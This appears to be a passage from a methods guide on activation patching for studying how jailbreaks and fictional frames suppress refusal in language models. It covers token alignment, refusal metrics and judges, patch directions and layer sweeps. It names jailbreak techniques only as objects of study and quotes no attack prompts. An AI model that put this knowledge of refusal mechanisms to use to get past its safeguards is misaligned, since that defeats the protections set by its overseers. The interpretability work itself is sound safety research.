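None of the one-to-one methods works for the main text if the request isn't repeated word for word. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) faced this problem with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Their dataset contains attacks from 35 methods, so they needed a rule that works for prompts of any format and length.

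The LOCA method ignores the system tokens, which are the same in both prompts, and matches the template tokens after the user's message one to one. For the message itself, it repeats states from the original request if that request is shorter than the jailbreak, or skips some if it is longer, to match the number of tokens in the jailbreak.

In the example, 120/15 = 8, so LOCA would use each plain state eight times. Plain token 1 would supply framed tokens 1 to 8, plain token 2 would supply tokens 9 to 16, and so on, up to plain token 15 for tokens 113 to 120. In general, framed token j receives the state of plain token j/8, rounded up. The following table compares this with request matching and with the software default of copying from the first token:

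| Framed token | What it is | Plain token under request matching | Under stretching | Copying from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of the persona | none | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | persona | none | 2 | 15 |
| 71 | request, 1st token | 1 | 9 | none |
| 80 | request, 10th token | 10 | 10 | none |
| 85 | request, 15th token | 15 | 11 | none |
| 120 | end of the instructions | none | 15 | none |

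Stretching gives every framed token a source state, so the experimenter can test the whole prompt, including the parts found only in the frame. But most of the pairs are meaningless. Of the 15 request tokens, only tokens 80 and 81 receive the state of their own word.

A more careful version fixes certain landmarks and stretches only the text between them. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used it to study how a model weighs short-term against long-term rewards. Their prompts have headed sections, such as a task and an objective, and the headings serve as landmarks. If a section runs from a to b in the source prompt and from a′ to b′ in the destination prompt, source token p goes to

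p′ = a′ + (p − a)/(b − a) × (b′ − a′).

In the example, the landmarks could be the first and last tokens of the request. Then a = 1, b = 15, a′ = 71 and b′ = 85, which gives p′ = p + 70, the same mapping as request matching. If the framed request had 17 tokens instead of 15, the formula would spread the 15 plain states over those 17 positions.

Landmarks don't help with text that appears in only one of the prompts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe a pair with 166 and 142 tokens, where the longer prompt has a 24-token section setting an eight-month deadline and the shorter prompt has no corresponding section. A fictional frame is a far more extreme case, because 105 of the 120 tokens in the example have no counterpart.

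### Similarity and random matching

Kumar and Ahuja also tried matching tokens by similarity. For each token in the jailbreak, this takes the token in the original request whose residual state points in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two states:

cos(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Matching tokens by cosine similarity can find repeated words wherever they occur, and it doesn't need any labels. But it selects the states that differ least in direction from those they replace, so it may understate what the fictional frame changed. The pairs can also vary from layer to layer, so a difference between two layers might come from the matching rather than from the model.

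The third rule Kumar and Ahuja tested, random matching, pairs each token of the jailbreak message with an arbitrary token of the original request. On Llama, it did about as well as stretching and similarity. They call this result counterintuitive and say it needs more investigation. They guess that most tokens in the original request have states in the same "safety" subspace, so almost any of them would work.

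That may be right, but how LOCA patches could explain much of the result. It doesn't replace whole states. It changes a state only along individual directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many learned features, some of which people can interpret. For a single feature with a direction v of length 1, the new state is

h_new = h − (v · h)v + (v · h_source)v.

The matched token therefore contributes only one number, v · h_source. The rest of the state is unchanged, including most of the information that identifies the word. If a feature responds to harmful requests in general, many of the request's tokens could supply a suitable number.

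LOCA also searches for the token and feature with the largest predicted effect. One Llama feature in the paper is number 125,009, so a 120-token message has roughly 15 million token-feature combinations. If random matching makes one combination useless, the search can pick another. All three rules match the template tokens after the message one to one, so the search can always use sensible pairs there.

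Stretching is also a weak baseline. In the example, it gives two of the 15 request tokens the state of their own word. Random matching would average one, since each token has a 1 in 15 chance. The test mostly compared two scrambled pairings, although similarity matching should have paired more tokens with their own word.

The result shows that the exact pairing of message tokens matters little for patches along single features chosen by a search, but it doesn't justify matching whole states at random. A whole-state patch replaces everything the model has computed at that token, including information about the word and its role in the sentence, and no search filters out the bad pairs. If refusal returned after such a patch, the cause could be the disruption from mismatched tokens. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies an attack that writes the start of the reply for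 the model, whole states from harmless prompts restored refusal as fully as those from harmful prompts.

It is therefore best to patch whole states one to one at the request tokens and answer-start tokens. Aligning tokens by stretching or similarity is better suited to exploration, or to jailbreaks that rewrite the request.

### Writing prompts of equal length

Many patching studies avoid the problem by using only prompts of equal length. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from errors in their input, excludes edits that change the number of tokens, then any remaining pairs of unequal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026) replaces drug names with invented ones and keeps only sets in which both the names and the full prompts have the same number of tokens. 168 sets remained after a further filter for cases with a measurable effect.

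This works well when the prompts differ by a word or two. A plain request is shorter than its framed version, but the experimenter can pad it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adds filler tokens to one input so that both runs have the same length. In the example, 70 filler tokens before the request and 35 after it would put the request at tokens 71 to 85 in both prompts.

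Padding the plain request makes its position numbers match those of the framed prompt, but it doesn't give the frame's tokens meaningful counterparts. Normally, the software masks filler tokens so that the model ignores them, and their states contain nothing worth copying into the persona tokens. If the model does attend to the filler, it is no longer responding to the plain request alone, and the experimenter would have to check that it still refuses.

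Equal lengths are more useful with the non-fictional prompt from the previous section. The experimenter could put 70 tokens of neutral text before the request and keep the frame's 35 tokens of closing instructions after it. Both prompts would then have the same length, with the request and closing instructions at the same positions in each. Patching the request tokens would test the difference between the fictional and neutral text without any change in position. The token pairs before the request would still be arbitrary, because a word in the persona may share its position with an unrelated word in the neutral text.

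This comparison complements the one with the plain request but doesn't replace it, since the neutral text may itself affect refusal. It also has to be prepared separately for each model family because their tokenizers split text differently. Two passages with 70 tokens each in Llama may have 68 and 73 in Gemma.

### Moving states to a different position

Request matching moves states to a new position, from token 1 to token 71 in the example. Whether this is safe depends on how the model encodes word order. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other current open models use *rotary position encoding*, which acts inside the attention heads and does not directly change the residual stream.

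Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones to decide how much to take from each, and the values are what it takes. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. If R_s is the rotation for position s, then a query q at position s and a key k at position t produce the score

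(R_s q) · (R_t k) = q · (R_(t−s) k).

The positions affect the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

If an experimenter copies the residual state of plain token 1 into framed token 71, the next layer computes a new key from that state and correctly rotates it for position 71. Copying a stored key is riskier because software usually stores keys after rotating them. A key copied from token 1 would keep its rotation for position 1, so its encoded distance from token 90 would be 89 tokens instead of 19. To avoid this, the experimenter must copy keys before they are rotated or rotate the copied keys by another 70 positions. Values don't have this problem because they aren't rotated.

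Researchers have moved residual states between positions. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies states from any token in a written chain of reasoning into the last token of a prompt that asks for the answer directly. Chen kept the models' default sequential position numbering, so the prefix shifted the position of every prompt token. Patching all prompt tokens still removed 74% to 82% of the prefix's effect, which suggests the shift did not badly damage the states.

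However, a residual state still depends partly on its old position. Attention in earlier layers shaped it while the token was at position 1. Older models such as GPT-2 also add a position vector directly to the residual stream, so copying a state also copies information about its old position.

### Token boundaries and chat templates

The same sentence doesn't always produce the same tokens. Many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. The first word of a plain request usually has no space before it, but inside a frame it may follow a space or an opening quotation mark. The final full stop may also merge with a closing quotation mark into a single token. A request that has 15 tokens on its own could then have 14 or 16 inside the frame, or it could still have 15 but with different first and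 last tokens.

If the request gained a token at the beginning, the rule "add 70" would be off by one for every later token. The experimenter can avoid this by applying the chat template and then comparing tokens rather than text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* compares its prompts token by token to find where they differ. For a framed request, the experimenter can find the longest run of tokens that both prompts share and leave out any mismatches at its edges. Putting the request on its own line in both prompts, without quotation marks, should prevent most mismatches.

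The answer-start tokens also need checking, because their number depends on the model and sometimes on its settings. Chowdhury and colleagues list four for Llama and three each for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has three when its thinking mode is on and seven when it is off, because the template then inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go.

The thinking setting also affects how soon the answer follows the last answer-start token. With thinking off, the model writes its answer immediately after that token. With thinking on, it first writes reasoning of varying length, so a patch at that token comes well before the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues used only the thinking-off setting for their final steering experiments on Qwen3. Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose a version of Qwen3 that never writes a reasoning block, partly to keep token positions fixed.

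Even studies of the same model draw the boundary in different places. Kumar and Ahuja include the marker that closes the user's turn among the tokens they match one to one. Chowdhury and colleagues included it when they first measured the internal states of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, but left it out of their final interventions on the frame's segments. The marker comes directly after the harmful request in the plain prompt, but after the closing instructions in the framed prompt. An average that includes it may therefore differ from one that doesn't, even at the same layer of the same model.

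## Measuring whether the patched model refuses

After each patch, the experimenter must judge whether the model has moved towards refusing. Generating and reading a full reply every time takes a lot of compute and reading time. Llama has 32 layers and four answer-start tokens, so patching each token at each layer takes 128 patches per pair of prompts, or 32,000 for 250 pairs. At 256 tokens per reply, that is about 8 million tokens. Researchers therefore usually start with measures that use only the model's scores for the first token of the reply, then generate full replies for a few selected patches.

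### The logit difference

The measure that takes the least computation is the logit difference D from the landmark example, with a refusing token and a complying token in place of the two cities. If the plain reply begins with "I" (as in "I can't help") and the framed reply begins with "Here", D is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here". In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) patched between harmful and harmless requests to compare ways of training models to refuse, using the most probable refusing and complying tokens.

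For a restoring patch, the normalised effect from the landmark example becomes

(D patched − D framed) / (D plain − D framed).

In an invented example, D is +4 for the plain request, −3 for the framed request and +2.2 after the patch. The effect is (2.2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 5.2/7, or 0.74. The patch has closed 74% of the gap in D between the two runs, but this doesn't mean that 74% of refusals have returned. The refusing token becomes more probable than the complying one once D passes 0, which here is an effect of 3/7, or 0.43. At +2.2, it is about nine times as probable. For a removing patch, "plain" and "framed" swap places in the formula.

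An effect below 0 means that the patch made the model even less likely to refuse. If D fell to −4.4, the effect would be −0.2. An effect above 1 means that the patched model favours the refusing token more strongly than it did on the plain request. This can happen when some components promote refusal and others suppress it. A patch that restores only the components that promote refusal will overshoot, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such a patch can look like a full recovery even though it covers only part of the mechanism.

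The ratio is also unreliable when the plain and framed runs have similar logit differences. If the differences are +0.5 and +0.1, a chance shift of 0.4 produces an effect of 1. Averaging D over all the requests before calculating a single ratio is safer, as is leaving out pairs with a very small gap.

More seriously, D can rise either because the refusing token's score rose or because the complying token's score fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can look successful, since it pulls the scores of all tokens closer together. In the example, a patch that gave both tokens equal scores would bring D to 0 and give an effect of 0.43. A patch might also make the model drop the frame's format and begin with "Sure" instead of a report heading. If the heading was the chosen complying token, D would rise even though the model was no closer to refusing. Checking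 the two tokens' scores separately reveals both cases.

### Why probabilities exaggerate some effects

It may seem more natural to measure the probability of the refusing token. But probability depends on the logits in a very uneven way. If the refusing and complying tokens were the only two options, the probability of refusing would be 1/(1 + e^(−D)). For the same invented pair of prompts, this gives:

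| D after the patch | Effect in logits | Probability of the refusing token | Effect in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| −3 (framed run) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| +1 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| +2.2 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| +4 (plain run) | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| +5.4 | 1.20 | 0.996 | 1.01 |

Moving D from −3 to −1 raises the probability by 22 percentage points, while moving it from −1 to +1 raises it by 46. Two components that each add 2 to D can therefore receive very different scores depending on where D started. In a sweep, the layer that happens to push the model over the threshold will stand out, while layers that contributed just as much will seem unimportant.

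Probability can also hide a patch's effect when it starts near 0 or 1, because it has little room to move further. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must choose the right name from two. One attention head is known to work against the right name. Before patching, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, too small to distinguish it from the other heads, but it stood out when they used the logit difference. Similarly, if the model hardly ever refuses a framed request, the probability of refusal has little room to fall, so states that push the model further towards compliance would appear to do nothing.

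The choice of metric can change which tokens seem to matter. In Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall experiment with GPT-2 XL, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference.

### Comparing all first tokens with KL divergence

The logit difference depends on two chosen tokens, and a model can begin a refusal or an answer in many ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this choice by comparing the probabilities of all possible first tokens:

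KL(plain ‖ patched) = Σ over tokens of P_plain × ln(P_plain / P_patched)

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Zhang and Nanda measure a patch by how far it reduces the divergence from the clean run, which here is the plain run. Dividing that reduction by KL(plain ‖ framed) gives an effect that can't exceed 1, so a patch that overshoots the plain run scores lower than one that matches it.

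KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, whether or not the difference has anything to do with refusal. Suppose the plain run gives "I" a probability of 0.90, and "Sorry" and "Here" 0.05 each. A patched run that gives "Sorry" 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each almost certainly refuses, while one that gives "Here" 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each probably complies. Both have a KL divergence of about 2.46 from the plain run.

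Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. If the results disagree, they trust the logit difference most. This advice suits tasks with a one-word answer, such as naming a city. But refusal is a property of the whole reply, so first-token measures aren't enough, even when they all agree.

### When the first word misleads

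Kumar and Ahuja used the first token both to choose their patches and to evaluate them. Their LOCA method searches for changes that reduce the KL divergence at the first token, and their "refusal rate" is the share of patched runs whose first token matches that of the reply to the original request. For Llama this rate reached 100% at layer 7, which shows only that every patched reply began with the expected token.

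They tested the shortcut on cases in which the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak, checking how often both responses began with the same word, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and spaces. The first words matched in 102 of 1,018 cases for Llama (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2 (5.5%). In such cases there is hardly any divergence to reduce, so the search has little to guide it. These cases may also count as successes in the refusal rate before the experimenter has changed anything.

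These percentages are reassuring only for a mixture of jailbreaks, because the matches were rare for most of the 35 methods but very common for a few. Someone studying a single frame could have the problem in nearly every prompt or in none, so they should compare the opening words of the unpatched replies before starting a sweep.

The failures occur because a reply can open like a refusal and then comply, and because a word that opens refusals can also begin other sentences. A patched model might also refuse with a different opening from the one it used for the plain request, and Kumar and Ahuja's measure would count this as a failure.

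As a partial check, Kumar and Ahuja generated full replies for 50 Llama examples after applying all 20 of LOCA's patches, then used an automatic classifier to assess whether each jailbreak still succeeded. LOCA again did better than the two competing methods at every layer tested. This supports their ranking of the methods, but it doesn't establish how often the first token correctly classified an individual reply. They also noticed that the classifier tended to label some successful jailbreaks harmless. They suggest that future work could compare the first several tokens instead of one.

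### Matching refusal phrases

The next method, which takes more compute, is to generate the reply and have a program search it for typical refusal phrases, such as apologies and statements of inability. This is fast and reproducible, and it can catch a refusal that begins with an unexpected word. It misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases, as seems to have happened with many of Gemma's refusals in the role-play study.

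A simple search also can't recognise a reply that refuses and then helps. Chowdhury and colleagues tried to deal with this by searching for 20 refusal patterns in the first 1,500 characters and 11 patterns typical of step-by-step instructions in the whole reply. They counted a reply with a refusal pattern as a non-refusal if it had at least 120 words and two or more instruction patterns. That rule should catch many replies that refuse and then comply, but it could also misclassify a long refusal that offers a safe alternative in steps. They also counted empty replies as non-refusals, so a patch that made the model output nothing would appear to have removed its refusal.

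A safety classifier can miss refusals that a list of phrases catches. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For one fine-tuned version of Gemma, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 36.0%, while Llama Guard 3, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, gave 0.0%. Llama Guard labels a needless refusal safe, as it would a helpful answer, because neither contains anything unsafe. On a framed request, an "unsafe" label is good evidence of harmful content, but a "safe" label could mean that the model refused, changed the subject or wrote nonsense.

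### Refusal, harmful compliance and "other"

The most faithful automatic measure is a judge, a language model that reads the whole reply and labels it according to written definitions. Chowdhury and colleagues used three labels:

- *Refusal*: the reply declines to help and gives no harmful assistance.
- *Harmful compliance*: the reply gives concrete assistance that materially advances a harmful goal, even if the assistance is partial or follows a disclaimer.
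- *Other*: the reply does neither. This includes safe discussion, irrelevant text, empty replies and fragments with too little substance.

These definitions suit fictional frames because they classify a reply by its content, regardless of its form. Usable instructions count as harmful compliance even when the model presents them as a simulation or in the third person. Threatening language or a promise to give instructions doesn't count unless the reply also contains concrete help.

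Without the third category, an experimenter can't tell whether a patch restored refusal or just made the answer worse. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' steering tests on Qwen2.5 tried to undo the effect of a frame's closing instructions. Harmful compliance fell by 9.7 percentage points, but refusal rose by only 1.9, and the share of responses classed as "other" rose by the remaining 7.8.

The "other" category also explains why two partial frames in the eight-version study had almost the same refusal rate but different rates of harmful compliance. With the persona and scenario, 25.8% of replies were "other", compared with 10.5% with the scenario and closing instructions.

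A judge can still misclassify replies. In the role-play study, the judge saw the original request and the reply but not the surrounding frame. This kept the frame from influencing the judge, but a reply that makes sense only within the frame might look irrelevant. In the final patching experiments, the model wrote at most 256 tokens, and the judge was told not to guess how an unfinished reply would continue. The judge could therefore label a reply with a long harmless introduction "other" even if harmful content would have followed. The study also used different judges for different experiments, so its refusal rates are easier to compare within an experiment than across experiments.

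Harmful compliance seems to be the hardest label to assign. It accounted for about 86% of the labels the judge marked as uncertain in the eight-version study.

### How many labels would have to be wrong

The role-play study has no representative human audit of its final labels, so the judge's error rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues instead calculated how many labelling errors it would take to erase a result. Their largest effect from attention heads came from replacing the outputs of three heads in Llama, which reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points over 258 requests. Each request has one labelled reply with the patch and one without it, so there are 516 labels, and changing one shifts the result by at most 1/258, or about 0.39 points. The true reduction could therefore be zero only if at least 145 labels (28.1%) were wrong in the direction that favours the reported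 effect.

If 10% of the labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the reduction would still be 36.4 points. Another result from the same experiments, an increase of 1.2 points, would disappear if three labels changed.

This calculation doesn't show that the judge made fewer than 145 mistakes. There is some reason for concern, because in the same partial frame the judge labelled 31.4% of Llama's unpatched replies to the benign counterparts as harmful compliance. If all of those labels were wrong, and the judge made the same mistake at the same rate on the harmful requests but only without the patch, about 81 of the labels on harmful requests would be wrong and the reduction would still be roughly 25 points. The largest effect would therefore probably remain even if the judge were rather poor, but its size is much less certain than its direction.

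A human audit could narrow this down. The readers should see a random sample of plain, framed and patched replies without knowing which is which. Including patched replies is especially important because patching may produce odd text that the judge labels less accurately than usual.

Even if every response were labelled correctly, some labels would change from run to run because the model's responses can change. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same fine-tuned Gemma model twice, always picking the highest-scoring token and using the same hardware, numerical precision and software version, but 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues compared each patched run with an unpatched run at matching settings, which removes one source of such differences. Repeating the unpatched run would show how many labels change without a patch.

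## Choosing the patch direction and sweeping layers and positions

The same component can look essential when tested with a patch meant to restore a behavior and irrelevant when tested with one meant to remove it, or the reverse, so it is important to know what each direction tests before sweeping the model.

### Sufficient to restore refusal, or necessary for it

A restoring patch starts with a framed request that the model answers. If refusal returns, the copied states were enough to restore it, even though the rest of the run still reflected the frame. A removing patch starts with a plain request that the model refuses. If the refusal disappears, it depended on the states the patch replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda, who call the two directions denoising and noising, warn that neither result implies the other.

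For example, in a hypothetical circuit, components A and B feed into component C, and the model refuses when C is on. All three are on in the plain run and off in the framed run.

Suppose C needs both inputs (C = A AND B). For example, A might signal that the request is harmful, and B that the model is speaking for itself rather than as a character. Restoring A alone doesn't turn C on, because B is still off, so the model still answers. But removing A alone is enough to turn C off and make the refusal disappear.

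Suppose either input is enough to turn C on (C = A OR B), as when two attention heads carry the same warning signal to the end of the prompt. Restoring A alone turns C on and brings back the refusal, but removing A alone changes nothing because B keeps C on.

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A | no refusal | refusal |
| Restore A and B | refusal | refusal |
| Remove A | no refusal | refusal |
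| Remove A and B | no refusal | no refusal |

If the experimenter tests one component at a time, restoring patches find both inputs of the OR circuit but neither input of the AND circuit. Removing patches do the reverse.

A frame can also stop the AND circuit from triggering refusal by turning off only one input. If it turns off B and leaves A on, restoring B brings refusal back, but patching A has no effect in either direction because A is on in both runs. The model could therefore still detect the harm, and need that signal to refuse, without any patch revealing it.

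Earlier components can be necessary even when a restoring patch at a later one succeeds. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron is enough to recover the completion, because its saved value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head's output, or only the vector for "Peace", has no effect. Yet removing the head's output, the vector or the neuron breaks the completion. Similarly, a state copied from layer 20 of the plain run already reflects the computation in all the layers below it.

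### Backup components and mixed results

Real components often contribute partially to an output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type of circuit, the ADDER, in which C = A + B. Patching in either direction detects A in such a circuit, because it changes C by A's share.

They used the two directions to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labeled a connection AND if they found it only with removing patches, OR if they found it only with restoring patches, and ADDER if they found it with both. They then cut one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output changed. Cutting one AND connection did about as much damage as cutting two, cutting one OR connection did little damage, and cutting two ADDER connections did much more damage than cutting one.

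The OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from components with different functions. GPT-2 small has no safety training, so these proportions say nothing about refusal, but the method of sorting could be applied to it:

| Restoring patch | Removing patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal returns | Refusal disappears | The state matters, and nothing else fully replaces it |
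| Refusal returns | Refusal remains | The state is one of several that can each cause refusal |
| No refusal | Refusal disappears | The state is one of several that refusal needs together |
| No refusal | Refusal remains | The state doesn't carry the difference, or carries too little of it to change the reply |

Whether a component is classed as AND, OR or ADDER depends on the cut-off for counting an effect. If the cut-off is stricter in one patch direction, an ADDER component may pass only in the other direction and be mistaken for an AND or OR component. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the same number of connections in both directions.

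OR circuits matter for refusal because models contain redundant components, such as attention heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3 when a removing patch disables it.

Six attention heads in *Refusal mechanisms* could push Llama 2 towards refusing harmless requests. But when the experimenters ablated these heads on a harmful request, or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless prompt, the model still refused strongly. The heads therefore seem to be part of an OR circuit. Chowdhury and colleagues also found unequal effects in the two directions when they swapped states between role-play prompts.

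Restoring patches are a sensible place to start because the aim is to find what the frame took away. Removing patches can then test whether refusal of the plain request depends on the same states. This second test is also needed because much of the practical advice on patching comes from experiments in one direction. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring patches and left the comparison with removing patches to future work.

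### Sweeping the model

To find where the difference between the runs lies, the experimenter repeats the patch at every layer and every token that the prompts share. A restoring sweep of the residual stream works as follows:

1. Run the plain request. Save the residual stream of each shared token after every layer, and record the logit difference D.
2. Run the framed request without a patch and record D.
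3. Choose one layer and one shared token. Run the framed request again, overwrite that token's residual stream after that layer with the saved state, and record D.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other combination of layer and shared token.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for all the pairs. For each combination, average D over the pairs and convert the average to a normalised effect.
6. Draw the effects as a grid, with layers along one axis and tokens along the other.

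Swapping the plain and framed requests gives the removing sweep.

Step 5 can only average over tokens that play the same role in every pair, such as the last token of each request. *Refusal mechanisms* padded the start of shorter prompts so that the last token of each object lined up. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted positions from the harmful word instead.

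Averaging can also hide opposite effects. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied instructions that forbid Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a certain word. Rana copied states from a run without the ban into a run with it, at the position where the answer begins. Copying late-layer states raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed the ban, but the same kind of patch lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had broken the ban. A single average would have hidden this reversal. Separate maps are therefore useful for requests whose refusal the frame removes and requests that the model still refuses.

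Rana's paper also shows a programming error that is easy to make in step 3. The first version of the code reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed, so a result could depend on the patches before it. The corrected version starts each patch from a fresh run, and Rana checks that patching nothing leaves the output exactly the same.

### The cost of a sweep and a faster approximation

In the example from the section on alignment, the prompts share 20 tokens: 15 request tokens, the marker that closes the user's turn, and Llama's four answer-start tokens. Sweeping these tokens across 32 layers takes 32 × 20 = 640 patched runs per pair, or 160,000 for 250 pairs. Sweeping in both directions doubles this. Testing each layer's 32 attention heads separately would take 20,480 runs per pair in one direction.

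Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches to the residual stream and moving to individual components later. The experimenter can also patch all 15 request tokens together, patch the other five together, and test only every fourth layer. With two token groups and eight layers, that takes 16 runs per pair. A finer sweep can then cover the layers where the effect changes.

*Attribution patching* replaces the patched runs with an estimate based on gradients. Let h be the residual stream at one layer and token, and let g be the gradient of D with respect to h in the framed run. Each entry of g gives the rate at which D would change if the corresponding entry of h changed slightly. The estimated change in D from a restoring patch is

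(h plain − h framed) · g.

Suppose h had only two entries, the plain state minus the framed state was (0.5, −0.2), and g was (4, 1). The estimate would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a model, gives g for every layer and token, so sweeping one pair takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass instead of 640 patched runs.

The estimate assumes that D changes at a constant rate from the framed state to the plain one. This holds for an ADDER circuit but not for an AND or OR circuit. An AND circuit can be written as C = A × B, where each input is 0 or 1. The gradient with respect to A is B, which is 0 in the framed run, so the estimated effect of restoring A is 0. An OR circuit can be written as C = A + B − AB. The gradient with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 in the plain run, so the estimated effect of removing A is 0.

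Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods miss AND connections when restoring and OR connections when removing. Patching one component at a time misses them too. A search that leaves each ineffective patch in place before trying the next will find one of the two inputs, but which one depends on the search order. Using gradients from both the plain and the framed run covers both types of connection and requires only one more backward pass per pair.

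Gradients can also miss effects that a real patch would reveal. If D rises only after a state has moved most of the way towards its plain value, the gradient at the starting point is close to zero. This is a particular concern for residual-stream patches, which replace the whole state at once. A reasonable compromise is to rank the layers and tokens by gradient, then run real patches on those with the largest estimates and on a random sample of the rest.

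### Patching several tokens or layers together

A patch at one token can fail because the relevant information is divided among several tokens. Patching the whole span can reveal the combined effect, but shows less precisely where it comes from.

Hu and colleagues measured how much the size of the patch affects how often a model refuses. They used 160 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and copied states from the harmful run into the harmless one. They patched one or three layers and one, three or six tokens, placing the patch either at the token just after the harmful word or at the last token of the prompt.

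Larger patches produced more refusals. When patches covered three layers and one token, Llama's refusal rate peaked above 60% just after the harmful word but stayed near 30% at the last token. When they covered six tokens, patches at the end of the prompt produced slightly more refusals than patches just after the harmful word. But the prompts were so short that the last six tokens usually included the one just after the harmful word, so this result doesn't show that the last token was more important.

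A window counted back from the end of a framed prompt can include closing instructions that the plain prompt lacks. Defining the window by labels, such as "request tokens", is safer than defining it by a number of tokens.

Patching the residual stream at several layers has different effects from doing the same with the outputs of individual components. The residual stream after layer 12 already contains everything that earlier layers added at that token. Patching it after layers 10, 11 and 12 still differs from patching it only after layer 12, because other tokens can then read the plain state in layers 11 and 12 instead of the framed state.

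An MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds, so a patch over several MLPs combines separate contributions. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLPs together in their study of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment and compared the result with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. With the original noise method and probability as the measure, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Patching single layers produced a fairly weak peak.

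They suggest two reasons for the difference. A window may block altered information that would otherwise enter between the patched layers, or several layers may perform a computation that none of them can complete alone. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects also helps distinguish the circuits described above. In the AND circuit, restoring A and B separately has no effect, but restoring them together has an effect of 1. In the OR circuit, restoring either or both has an effect of 1. A joint effect larger than the sum therefore suggests that components depend on one another, while a smaller one suggests redundancy. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

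### Reading the map

The following table gives invented normalised effects from a restoring sweep of a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 31.

| Where the patch replaces the residual stream | Request tokens, all together | Closing marker | First answer-start token | Last answer-start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After layer 4 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
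| After layer 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| After layer 12 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| After layer 16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| After layer 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| After layer 31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows would be the same for any model with rotary position encoding. Before layer 0, the shared tokens have identical vectors in both prompts, so copying them changes nothing. After layer 31, the last token's vector alone determines the first word of the reply. Any other values in these rows would suggest a programming error.

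The early-layer effect at the request tokens and the large late-layer effect at the last token are also expected. Patching the request tokens in early layers undoes the influence of the persona and scenario on them. The effect shrinks in later layers because other tokens have already attended to the altered states.

The most informative part of the map lies between these two regions, where the effect moves from the request to the last token (between layers 8 and 16 in this example). The closing marker has the largest effect after layer 12, which suggests that information about whether to refuse collects there before it reaches the last token. The next step would be to patch every layer from 9 to 15, then separate the attention and MLP outputs.

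Many published maps compare harmful and harmless requests, and their early layers look different from those in a map of plain and framed requests. The two prompts in those published maps contain different words, so copying the changed word's vector at the bottom of the model effectively turns one prompt into the other and should have an effect close to 1. With plain and framed requests, most of the frame's influence is initially in the frame's own tokens, which have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so the effects after layer 4 in the table are very small.

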